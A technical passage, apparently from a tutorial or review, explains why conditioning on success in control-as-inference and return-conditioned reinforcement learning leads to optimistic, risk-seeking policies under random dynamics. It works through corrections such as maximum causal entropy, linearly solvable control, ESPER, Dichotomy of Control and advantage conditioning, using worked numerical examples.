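A real agent that copies these action frequencies calls 88% of the time and gets half of those calls wrong. It averages −4.6, worse than the −4 it would get from choosing among the three actions at random. The policy that maximizes return plus causal entropy has to choose before the toss. Its weights are $e^{-5}$ for each call and $e^{-2}$ for passing, so it passes 91% of the time and averages −2.3.

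Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the causal version because earlier methods treated all the states as information available in advance, although an agent learns a later state only after acting. They also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes a forecaster's worst-case log-loss, a penalty that is large when an action occurs that the forecaster thought unlikely. The forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far, and the worst case is taken over all agent behaviour that matches the known averages. Maximizing trajectory entropy and then averaging out the future states gives no such guarantee.

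Using the wrong entropy can also make a model miss the need to recover from accidents. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent that crosses a grid towards a yellow tile while wind sometimes pushes it down towards red ones. A trajectory-level model discounts the chance of slipping, so it doesn't predict that the agent will correct its course after a slip.

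### Wrong rewards from the wrong model

To infer a reward, an algorithm starts with a guess, computes the policy that an agent with that reward would follow, and runs the policy forward to see how often each feature occurs. It then raises the reward for features the real agent produced more often than the policy did and lowers it for those the real agent produced less often. It repeats this until the two match on average. If the model of the agent is optimistic, the algorithm distorts the reward to compensate.

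*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010), the thesis version of the causal method, includes an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify. An agent can reach its goal by a long, certain path or try a shortcut that works half the time. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for a failed shortcut, so the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. A trajectory-level model penalizes the assumption that the shortcut will work by only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the agent discounts later rewards enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut. An observer who relied on that prediction and saw the agent take the long path would count this sensible choice as evidence against the true rewards.

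The bet shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an observer knows every return except that of the bad outcome, and sees that the agent almost never gambles. The trajectory-level model cannot explain this with any value for the bad outcome, because it predicts gambling at least 94% of the time however large the loss is. If the good outcome's return is the unknown one instead, the observer can fit the behaviour of an agent that gambles two times in a million, but only by concluding that the good outcome is worth −15.8, when its true value is 0.

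This false reward reproduces the agent's behaviour in the original bet but fails when the odds change. If the good outcome became 95% likely, gambling would average −1 and be the better choice. Under the inferred reward it would average −16, so a robot trained on that reward would still refuse the bet.

Causal entropy removes this source of error, though several rewards may still fit the data equally well. Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal method on five noisy flights of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The best controller for the inferred costs did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured on the true costs. An earlier method, which looked for costs that made the flights optimal, did poorly. No such costs existed, so the comparison shows the value of allowing for mistakes more than that of choosing the right entropy. The thesis applied causal models to larger problems,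 including over 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

Gleave and Toyer describe maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents. But not every maximum-entropy method makes the correction. According to Gleave and Toyer, guided cost learning, a popular method that needs no model of the environment, builds on the trajectory-level version and is well founded only for deterministic dynamics. Many key results for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, another popular method, are also limited to deterministic dynamics. Anyone who uses these methods on noisy data should check whether chance events affect the choices they are trying to explain.

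### Is the corrected procedure still inference?

Holding the dynamics fixed keeps the approximation further from the exact posterior, which would normally make it a worse one. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to reduce decisions to Bayes' rule. In the bet, the log-probability of success is −2.93, and the best bound with the true dynamics is −5.69. A statistician would usually treat the gap of 2.76 as an error and look for a richer family of distributions, but doing so here would bring the gambling back. The quality of the decision therefore depends on the restriction, which comes from outside the probability model and isn't a compromise to save computation.

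Levine calls the fixed-dynamics derivation "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the framework of graphical models, then shows that it is a case of structured variational inference. This places the derivation within a standard inference method, but that method allows any family of distributions, so it doesn't explain why the right family is the one that holds the dynamics fixed. The dynamics should stay fixed because the agent can choose its actions but not how the environment responds to them. The joint distribution of states and actions doesn't contain this information about control.

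Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give a different answer, which is that planning is its own type of inference. They write each familiar type as a search for the distribution $q$ that maximizes the average log-weight of trajectories plus an entropy term. Finding the single most probable trajectory uses no entropy term. Ordinary posterior inference uses

$$\mathcal{H}(s_1) + \sum_t \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1},a_t \mid s_t)$$

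and planning uses

$$\mathcal{H}(s_1) + \sum_t \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

The difference between these two is $\sum_t \mathcal{H}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the causal entropy. On this account, planning is inference without a bonus for random actions. The classification also lets the team adapt a standard inference algorithm to problems with too many states to list. On 5,000 small random problems, the adapted algorithm beat all the other types of inference when the dynamics were highly random. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact versions of two older types did better than this approximate one.

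Removing the credit for random actions does not remove the optimism, however. At any positive reward scale, planning in this sense maximizes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]$, and the transitions in $q$ can still move away from the true ones. For the bet at $\beta = 1$, the two corrections combine as follows:

| Probability of the risky action | Credit for random actions | No credit |
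|---|---|---|
| Transitions free to change | 94% (exact posterior) | 100% (planning as inference) |
| True transitions | 0.0002% (Levine's correction) | 0% (maximizing expected return) |

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recover ordinary planning by letting $\beta$ approach zero, where only the true transitions remain. Without the credit for random actions, a low $\beta$ no longer makes the agent indecisive. In the bet, the agent always plays safe once $\beta$ is below about 0.46.

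They show that Levine's restriction is a limit of the same kind. If the penalty for changing the transitions grows without bound while the weight on the policy's entropy stays fixed, the best distribution keeps the true transitions without a separate rule. This makes the restriction look less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose an infinite penalty for changing the transitions and a finite one for changing the policy.

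*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) takes up the classification and rewrites the planning objective as a standard variational one with an added entropy term. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) build on that form in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* to study agents that also plan to gain information. They credit the added term with solving optimistic inference and turning the objective into expected reward. The table shows that the term isn't enough when outcomes are random, because the transitions must also stay at their true values.

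Their description of the modelling choices is more persuasive. They argue that planning by inference requires specifying a probability model, the role of each variable (including which ones the agent controls), and the entropy terms that select the objective. The restriction on the dynamics is then part of the problem statement, along with the rewards, though it still doesn't follow from Bayes' rule and the probability model.

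Plain conditioning on success also gives the corrected policy if success depends on an action's prospects rather than its outcome. In the bet, if the risky action has a success probability of $e^{-18}$ and the safe action $e^{-5}$, regardless of what happens afterwards, Bayes' rule gives exactly the policy that takes the risky action about two times in a million. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia similarly interpret maximum causal entropy as a belief that the agent is exponentially biased towards policies with high expected reward. In a longer task, however, each action's success probability would have to be $\exp(Q_t(s,a))$, with $Q_t$ from the corrected backup. Computing these probabilities requires averaging over the true dynamics and solving the planning problem first.

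## Check whether a correction is needed at all

In some problems, holding the dynamics fixed gains nothing, because conditioning on success already gives the corrected policy.

### No chance events

With deterministic dynamics, the exact and corrected backups are the same. Levine shows that this also holds for whole trajectories. The exact posterior then belongs to the family of distributions that keep the true dynamics, so searching that family for the distribution closest to the posterior finds the posterior itself.

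The starting state can still be random. Conditioning on success makes favourable starting states look more common than they are, but the policy chooses actions separately in each state, so this does no harm if the agent can see where it starts.

The corrected policy still isn't the one with the highest expected return, because it depends on the prior and the reward scale. If one action returns $d$ more than another, conditioning multiplies the prior odds of choosing it over the other by $e^{\beta d}$. Suppose the better action returns 2 more and the prior takes it 10% of the time. Conditioning raises its probability to 45% at $\beta = 1$ and to 99.96% at $\beta = 5$. A high $\beta$ is safe here because neither action is a gamble, whereas in the earlier bet it made the exact posterior put more weight on the gamble.

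Ito and Kashima prove that attitude to risk makes no difference in this setting, which is surprising, since the policy itself chooses at random. Their objective scores a trajectory by its return minus the sum of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, up to a constant. Under the best policy, each step contributes

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} = V_t(s_t) - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$$

and these differences add up to $V_1(s_1)$ on every trajectory. All trajectories from the same starting state therefore get the same score, and a risk-seeking agent has no variation to seek.

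Chance events also don't distort the policy if their effect doesn't depend on the action. For example, if an employer adds a random bonus to everyone's pay regardless of what they do, the bonus multiplies every action's weight by the same factor, the average of the exponentiated bonus, and normalizing the weights cancels that factor.

### Buying better odds

Under the exact posterior, an agent seems to improve its odds in exchange for a penalty equal to a KL divergence. In the bet, it can't actually change the odds. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies problems in which it can. The agent chooses the transition probabilities directly and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between them and the passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe what happens if it does nothing.

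In Todorov's simplest example, heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The coin is fair, but the agent can bias it. Leaving it alone costs 0.5 on average, and making tails certain costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The best choice is a 27% chance of heads, which costs 0.38 in total: 0.27 for the heads that still occur and 0.11 for the bias. Conditioning the fair coin on success gives the same answer:

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-1}}{0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\,e^{0}} \approx 0.27$$

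*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) extends this to whole tasks by writing the total cost as a single KL divergence, which is smallest when the agent's distribution over trajectories equals the exact posterior. If the agent in the bet could actually change the outcome probabilities at this KL cost, the risky action would be worth −2.3, the same value the exact backup gives it.

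Todorov calls such problems linearly solvable, because the backward messages satisfy a linear equation and the algorithm never has to search over actions:

$$m(s) = e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,m(s')$$

The agent's objective still includes the KL penalty, so its policy stays somewhat random and it prefers states from which many routes lead to the goal. Raising the reward scale makes this preference negligible. Todorov used this to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. With a penalty of 40 per step, the method gave every path length correctly after rounding and ran about five times faster than a conventional algorithm. A much larger penalty would have made some of the messages too small for the computer to represent.

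Researchers disagree about how many real problems fit. Todorov argues that most control problems of practical interest can still be handled, and offers a way to translate ordinary actions into this form. On a machine-repair problem, the translated policy did 0.9% worse than the best one, while a random policy did 64% worse, though Todorov had no general bound on the error. Ito and Kashima object that agents usually can't set transition probabilities as they like. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) gives a condition that helps decide individual cases. Anything the controller can bring about must also be possible by chance, and vice versa. Playing a lottery doesn't meet this condition, because nothing the player does changes the draw.

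### A cart in the wind

Engineers often work with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Suppose a cart is a distance $x$ from its target. The controller pushes it by $u$, and then wind moves it by a random amount with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + u + \text{wind})^2$$

where $r$ is the price of effort. The wind adds $\sigma^2/2$ to the expected cost whatever the controller does, so the best push is $u = -x/(1+r)$ in any weather.

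Now use control as inference, with a flat prior over pushes. Averaging the exponential of the second cost over the wind divides its weight by $1+\beta\sigma^2$, so the posterior's average push is

$$u = -\frac{x}{1 + r(1+\beta\sigma^2)}$$

With $r = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and the cart starting at $x = 1$, the figures are:

| Wind variance $\sigma^2$ | Best push | Average push in the posterior | Cost of that push, beyond $\sigma^2/2$ |
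|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.48 | 0.251 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0.278 |
| 10 | −0.50 | −0.08 | 0.424 |

Noise therefore does little harm while $\beta\sigma^2$ is small. If effort carries no penalty, noise does no harm to the average push, because the best push then goes straight to the target. In longer tasks, the same weakening happens at every step, and Ito and Kashima give the general formula.

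Without wind and with a flat prior, the average push is the best push at every reward scale, although the policy still varies around it. Watson and colleagues recover the standard controller only when the noise vanishes and the prior is uninformative. A Gaussian prior with variance $v$, centred on not pushing, acts like an extra effort penalty of $1/(\beta v)$. With $v = 1$, the average push shrinks to −0.33 even without wind. Raising $\beta$ weakens the prior's influence but makes any wind more harmful.

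The cart also shows how path-integral control avoids the problem. This method treats the push and the wind as the same kind of force. Shifting a Gaussian by $u$ produces a KL divergence of $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so dividing all costs by $\lambda = r\sigma^2$ makes the real effort cost equal to the KL penalty. We can then start with the cart moving only by wind and condition on success, which has probability $\exp(-x'^2/(2\lambda))$ for a final position $x'$. The average final position is then $xr/(1+r)$. Getting there takes a push of $-x/(1+r)$, which is the correct push for any amount of wind.

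Both calculations condition on success. The first treats the wind as separate from the agent's choice and overestimates how favorable the wind will be. The second uses the wind as the prior for the agent's own movement.

The reward scale must equal $1/(r\sigma^2)$, so the user no longer chooses it. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen describes noise as playing the role of temperature and finds that the best control can change qualitatively once noise passes a critical level.

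If movement is possible in several directions, the same value of $\lambda$ has to work for all of them. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) states the condition as $\lambda I = R\nu$, where $R$ is the matrix of penalties on effort and $\nu$ is the covariance of the noise. The penalty must therefore be smaller in directions with more noise. A boat that can only push itself forwards breaks the condition if the wind also blows it sideways. Todorov regards disturbances that the controls can't match as a more serious limitation than the form of the cost function.

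### Text written in one pass

When a language model writes an answer without interruption, it chooses every token (a word or word fragment), and appending a token involves no chance. Conditioning on success then matches a standard way of training language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse training that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model:

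$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{with the best policy} \quad \pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $x$ is a complete text and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here. The best policy is the exact posterior, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Training searches for this posterior by variational inference. In the bet, holding the transitions fixed prevented gambling, but here there are no transitions, so that restriction has no effect.

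Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want this even if the reward were perfect, and conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. Whether they are right depends on the task. Someone who wants stories needs variety, while someone with an arithmetic question mostly wants the right answer. They argue that a full distribution helps even with arithmetic, because it measures the model's uncertainty and allows methods such as choosing the most common of several answers. They admit that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on practical settings such as $\beta$.

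If a program marks each finished answer right or wrong, multiplying the token probabilities conditioned on success gives the original model's distribution over right answers. A policy that used these exact probabilities would always be right, even if the original model was right only once in a thousand attempts. In practice, a network only approximates this policy, and questions the model never answers correctly provide no successful examples to train on.

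### Tools, users and other agents

The two methods agree when the model writes all the text, but they can differ once someone or something else writes part of it, because the reward then depends on chance again. Suppose an assistant can send one of two messages, each equally likely under the prior. The first earns a reward of 5 from one user in ten and nothing from the rest, while the second always earns 1. Weighting past conversations by the exponential of their reward gives the first message a probability of 85%, because the few high rewards dominate. KL-regularized training, which averages the reward over real replies, gives it only 38%.

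A search tool that sometimes fails, a grader who scores inconsistently and a website that changes between visits all have similar effects. Other agents add another difficulty because they may respond to the new policy in ways the old data don't show.

Chance also makes training errors harder to judge. For deterministic dynamics, Russo bounded the gap between the learned and the exact success rates by $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess prediction loss on successful runs. The general bound is $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, with a factor for distribution shift:

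$$M = \max_s \frac{\text{visits to } s \text{ when the success-conditioned policy acts}}{\text{visits to } s \text{ in the old policy's successful runs}}$$

With deterministic dynamics, the policy reproduces the successful runs exactly, so $M = 1$.

Suppose instead that a search tool fails half the time. The original model always succeeds when the tool works, but recovers from a failure only 1% of the time. Failures then appear in only about 1% of successful runs. The exact success-conditioned policy always recovers, so it would succeed every time. A trained policy that recovers half the time has an excess loss of only 0.007, but its success rate is 75%. The deterministic bound would have allowed a gap of 6 percentage points. Here $M$ is about 50, and the general bound allows 42. (Russo's paper prints the ratio upside down. That would make $M$ about 2 and the bound 8 points, less than the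 actual gap of 25.)

### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how well a return-conditioned policy does when the dynamics are almost deterministic. They assume unlimited data, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their theorem has three requirements:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of runs in the data achieve exactly the target return.
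- **Near-determinism.** In every state, each action has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by each reward as it arrives, as in the Decision Transformer.

The policy's expected return then falls short of the average target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With suitable targets, the conditioned policy's return is at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$ below the best possible. If $\varepsilon = 0$ and the user asks for the highest achievable return in each starting state, the policy is optimal whenever the coverage $\alpha$ is above zero.

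An example with 10 steps, an accident rate of 0.1% per step and a target that 10% of runs achieve shows where $1/\alpha$ comes from. At most 1% of all runs contain an accident, but these could make up a tenth of the runs that hit the target. The policy might then imitate actions that worked only because of those accidents. The second bound allows a loss of 1.3 out of a possible 10. At an accident rate of 1%, it allows a loss of 13, which is more than the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

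The accident rate therefore has to be small compared with the coverage. Suppose an action returns 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Its outcome is almost deterministic, but every run that returned 1 was an accident, so conditioning on a return of 1 will yield only 0.001 on average.

Coverage can also fail when the dynamics are deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a larger ring around it. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so almost no run had a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, both did well, though a method that learned action values did better.

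Return conditioning was competitive on a simulated hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect. Having so few demonstrations made one value-learning method unstable. With 5,000 runs from a trained policy, the value-learning methods performed well again.

### A table and a short test

| Situation | Why no correction is needed | What still differs from maximizing return | What breaks the agreement |
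|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic dynamics | Each action has one next state | Prior and $\beta$ | Random transitions |
| Same random amount added to every action's return | It cancels | Prior and $\beta$ | Noise that depends on the action |
| Linearly solvable problem | The agent really pays for better odds | The KL price | Chance events it cannot influence |
| Path-integral control | Effort cost equals the KL price | Noise fixes $\beta$ | Disturbances the controls can't match |
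| Linear dynamics, quadratic cost, no noise | The average action is optimal under a flat prior | Random variation around the average | Noise, unless $\beta\sigma^2$ is small |
| Text written in one pass | The model chooses every token | Prior and $\beta$ | Tools, users, random grading |
| Return conditioning, almost deterministic | Few matching runs depend on accidents | The user must know the best target | Accidents common relative to coverage |

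A practitioner can check a particular system in four steps.

1. List everything in a run that the agent doesn't choose, including tool results, replies and grades. If the list is empty, skip the correction and check only the prior and the reward scale.
2. Otherwise, return to the same state, repeat the same action and see whether the result changes. If 300 repeats all agree, the chance of a different result is probably below 1%. For return conditioning, compare the chance of an accident during a run with the share of runs that reach the target.
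3. If results vary, multiply rewards by $\beta$, estimate the value $V$ of each possible next state, and compute $\log\mathbb{E}[e^V] - \mathbb{E}[V]$ for each action. This is the optimism that conditioning adds. Equal amounts cancel, but in the bet the risky action gets 15.7 and the safe one gets 0. A small sample can miss a rare jackpot, so also consider outcomes that haven't yet occurred.
4. If the differences are large enough to change which action looks best, ask whether the agent can really buy those odds at the KL price. If it can't, hold the dynamics fixed.

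## Choose what to condition on when outcomes are random

A planner with the transition probabilities can hold them fixed. A return-conditioned policy can't, because it only learns which actions went with which returns. If chance helped produce a return, conditioning on that return selects the lucky runs and leaves out the unlucky ones that began the same way. One remedy is to condition on a different trajectory statistic, which is a function of the whole run.

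### More data doesn't stop the gambling

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example in which an agent chooses once among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, so it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble and averages −5. The policy that collected the data chose among them at random.

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. The sure action produced that return every time and the second action half the time, so the probability of gambling is

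$$P(\text{gamble} \mid R=1) = \frac{\frac13\times\frac12}{\frac13\times\frac12+\frac13\times 1} = \frac13$$

The policy's expected return is $\frac13(-2.5)+\frac23(1) \approx -0.17$, although a guaranteed return of 1 is available. More data would only make the estimate of one third more precise.

### Which goals a policy can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues ask which goals avoid this problem. Let $I(\tau)$ be the trajectory statistic, $z$ the value that the user requests, and $h_t$ everything that has happened up to and including state $s_t$. With unlimited data, the policy copies the action frequencies of the runs that reached $z$:

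$$\pi_z(a_t \mid h_t) = p(a_t \mid h_t, I(\tau)=z)$$

They call the goal consistently achievable if every run of this policy ends with $I(\tau)=z$. Their theorem is that this happens if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau)=z) = p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t)$$

In other words, learning that a run reached the goal must reveal nothing about how its chance events turned out.

To prove the "if" half, write out the probability of a run under the new policy:

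$$\prod_t \pi_z(a_t \mid h_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t,z)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t,z) = p(\tau \mid z)$$

Because the action terms match by construction and the transition terms match by assumption, the policy reproduces the runs in the data that reached the goal, in the same proportions.

For the "only if" half, Paster and colleagues consider a new policy whose runs all reach the goal. Conditioning those runs on the goal changes nothing, so they conclude that the transition probabilities must be unchanged. But the condition concerns the runs in the data, which can differ from the new policy's runs. Suppose chance sends an agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and pressing the right button in either room guarantees success. The data policy pressed the right button 90% of the time in the first room and 10% in the second. The conditioned policy always presses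 it and always succeeds. Yet 90% of the successful runs in the data went through the first room, so conditioning on success changed the probability of entering that room from 50% to 90%.

The "only if" half therefore holds only in a weaker form. Conditioning may change the odds of a chance event, but it must not rule out an event that can happen. In the gambling environment, conditioning on a return of 1 rules out a loss of 6, because none of the runs that returned 1 included that loss.

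The stricter condition is still useful because it guarantees a correct forecast of the policy's return. Suppose the first room also pays a bonus of 10. Successful runs in the data earned an average bonus of 9, but the new policy will average only 5. If conditioning leaves the transitions unchanged, the policy's average return will equal that of the matching runs.

The policy must also condition on its past actions. An earlier version of the theorem allowed policies that see only the current state, and *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) refuted it with a deterministic two-step task. Suppose one group of runs contains only left-left and right-right, in equal numbers. A policy that conditions on the group but not on its first move goes left half the time at each step, so half its runs are left-right or right-left. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem and report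 that policies without memory still worked well in practice.

### ESPER's three phases

A run's return usually depends on chance, but the average return of a suitable group of runs doesn't have to. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did, then conditions on each group's average return.

In the first phase, one network assigns each run to a cluster $I(\tau)$ and another predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster. Together they minimize

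$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t \mid s_t,I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau))\big]$$

The coefficients $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the weight of each term and have nothing to do with the reward scale. A third network predicts the next state and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau))\big]$$

The first loss favours clusters that help predict actions but not chance events. Training alternates between the two losses, so the third network learns to use any clue about chance in the clusters, and the clustering network then learns to remove it. Without the term for actions, putting every run into one cluster would minimize the first loss.

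The second phase trains a network $f$ to predict the return from the cluster by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - f(I(\tau)))^2\big]$$

The best prediction is the cluster's average return. In practice, the network estimates the return still to come, $\hat R_t$, separately at each step.

The third phase trains the policy to predict actions from the state and this average instead of the actual return:

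$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\hat R_t)\big]$$

In the gambling environment, the ideal clusters correspond to the three actions, whose average returns are 1, −2.5 and −5. Conditioning on an average return of 1 now selects only the action with a guaranteed return.

If the dynamics are deterministic, there is no luck to remove, so each run can have its own cluster and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On nine standard datasets of simulated robot movement, where chance plays little part, the two methods scored about the same on average.

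### Three tests from 2022

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that learns action values and deliberately keeps its estimates low. These are the best average returns each method reached, where the highest possible is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
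| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that one time in five it fails to block the rightmost column. The agent moves first and can always win with perfect play. It can also stack pieces in the rightmost column and hope. Half the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacked. (The paper's text puts the limit for return conditioning at 0.2. That fits the 0.24 reached by a simpler network, while the transformer reached 0.8.)

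2048 is a sliding puzzle in which a new tile appears at a random place after each move. In the team's shortened version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The data mixed games by a random player with games by a trained one. With all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them, return conditioning did no better, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested returns.

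The team also trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling task, and those whose clusters helped predict chance events performed worse, which is consistent with the theory. ESPER has practical limits. It needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, and the team tuned the number of clusters for each task.

### Why two opposite claims are both right

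Paster and colleagues write that return conditioning "can fail dramatically" when outcomes are random. Russo's proof that exact success conditioning "cannot degrade performance" concerns a different success event.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The risky action returns 10 or −10 and the safer one returns 6 or 4, each with equal probability. Their averages are 0 and 5, so a data policy that picks each action half the time averages 2.5. Decision Transformers are commonly conditioned on the highest return in the data. Here that is 10, which only the risky action can return, so the resulting policy always takes that action and averages 0.

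Russo's guarantee applies to the faithful label. In this example, that label marks a return of 10 as a success with probability 100%, 6 with 80%, 4 with 70% and −10 with 0%. The risky action then succeeds 50% of the time and the safer one 75%. Conditioning on success lowers the probability of choosing the risky action to 40% and raises expected return from 2.5 to 3.

Paster and colleagues compare the conditioned policy with the best policy, while Russo compares it with the policy that produced the data. In the gambling environment, the data policy has an average return of −2.17, so conditioning on a return of 1 improves on it greatly but still produces a bad policy.

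In 2048, the return is always 0 or 1, so requesting 1 is the same as using the faithful label. Russo's guarantee therefore applies to exact conditioning in this game. The policy falls short because it is cautious and keeps some of the random player's behavior.

Connect Four is similar. Suppose the strong player always wins and the stacking player wins one game in five. Then one in six wins in the data comes from stacking. A policy that imitates the winners would win 87% of its games, for an average return of 0.73, not far from the measured 0.8. ESPER can do better by telling the two players apart. In 2048, the average returns it assigned to runs matched the performance of the policies that generated the data.

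The faithful label doesn't meet Paster and colleagues' condition, because the risky action always yielded 10 in the example's successful runs. Conditioning on this label still improves the policy, since improving on the data doesn't require the transition probabilities to stay the same under conditioning, although forecasting the policy's return does.

### Separate the agent's choices from the world's

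Villaflor and colleagues study simulated driving, where the same turn can succeed or cause a crash depending on what other drivers intend. They train one model of the car's behaviour and another of its surroundings. Each model learns its own latent variable, a short code, from recorded runs. One value of the behaviour code might correspond to following the car ahead closely, and one value of the surroundings code to an oncoming car turning across the road.

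Each code has a limited number of values and stays fixed while the program plans, so the program can simulate every behaviour against every possible response. It then chooses the behaviour whose worst result is best. With eight values for each code, it simulates 64 combinations however far ahead it looks. In the example, the worst results are −10 and 4, so it takes the safer action.

The method outperformed earlier ones on the team's simulated driving tasks. But it replaces optimism with pessimism rather than maximizing expected return, so it would choose a certain return of 1 over an even chance of 0 or 100. People may want a self-driving car to behave this way.

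Yang and colleagues object that the codes can still contain information about chance outcomes, because the networks that produce them take the whole run as input. If the code for the agent's behaviour also records that a gamble succeeded, the agent can't reproduce the result by choosing that code.

Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, forbids this explicitly. The policy conditions on a learned code $z$, which must satisfy two constraints at every step:

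$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t,a_t)=0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The second constraint is Paster and colleagues' condition applied to every value of the code, and the first extends it to random rewards. In practice, the program penalizes any link it detects between the code and chance events, so the constraints hold only approximately.

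Yang and colleagues criticize ESPER for ignoring random rewards. The problem seems less serious than it sounds, because ESPER's published pseudocode forms clusters from states and actions alone. Randomness that affects only the rewards can't influence those clusters, and the second phase averages it out.

Dichotomy of Control's other criticism of ESPER is stronger. ESPER gives the policy only a cluster's average return, so the policy can't distinguish two very different behaviours with the same average. For example, passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right, but a policy without memory that mixes the two may hit it. Dichotomy of Control distinguishes the two behaviours by conditioning on the code itself.

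To act, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return $V(z)$ of each code's runs, and uses the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that $V(z)$ equals the policy's true expected return if the constraints hold, the data reflect the real environment and training makes no errors. Because the result concerns averages rather than individual runs, it also holds for policies without memory when the environment is a Markov decision process.

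With limited data, luck can again affect the choice at this last step, because the program picks the highest of many noisy estimates. If 100 codes were equally good and each estimate had an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate would be about 2.5 too high on average.

In tests, the method came close to the best possible result in the earlier example, where a good action is rare in the data and return conditioning chooses each action half the time. The tests also included FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent often slips sideways. When the agent that collected the data had acted at random 30% of the time, the method and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. At 50%, the method was ahead at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while the method still did reasonably well.

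### Condition on advantage

More recent work in robotics labels individual actions by their advantage over the policy's average. The true advantage depends only on the state and the action, and not on what happened afterwards. A label $O$ based on it therefore leaves the next transition alone:

$$P(s' \mid s,a,O) = P(s' \mid s,a)$$

In Villaflor and colleagues' example, the risky action has an advantage of −2.5 and the safer one has an advantage of 2.5, so conditioning on a positive advantage always selects the safer action. In the gambling environment, it always selects the sure payment.

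The difficulty is that a robot rarely tries the same action twice in exactly the same situation. Amin and colleagues therefore estimate each advantage from a single run:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

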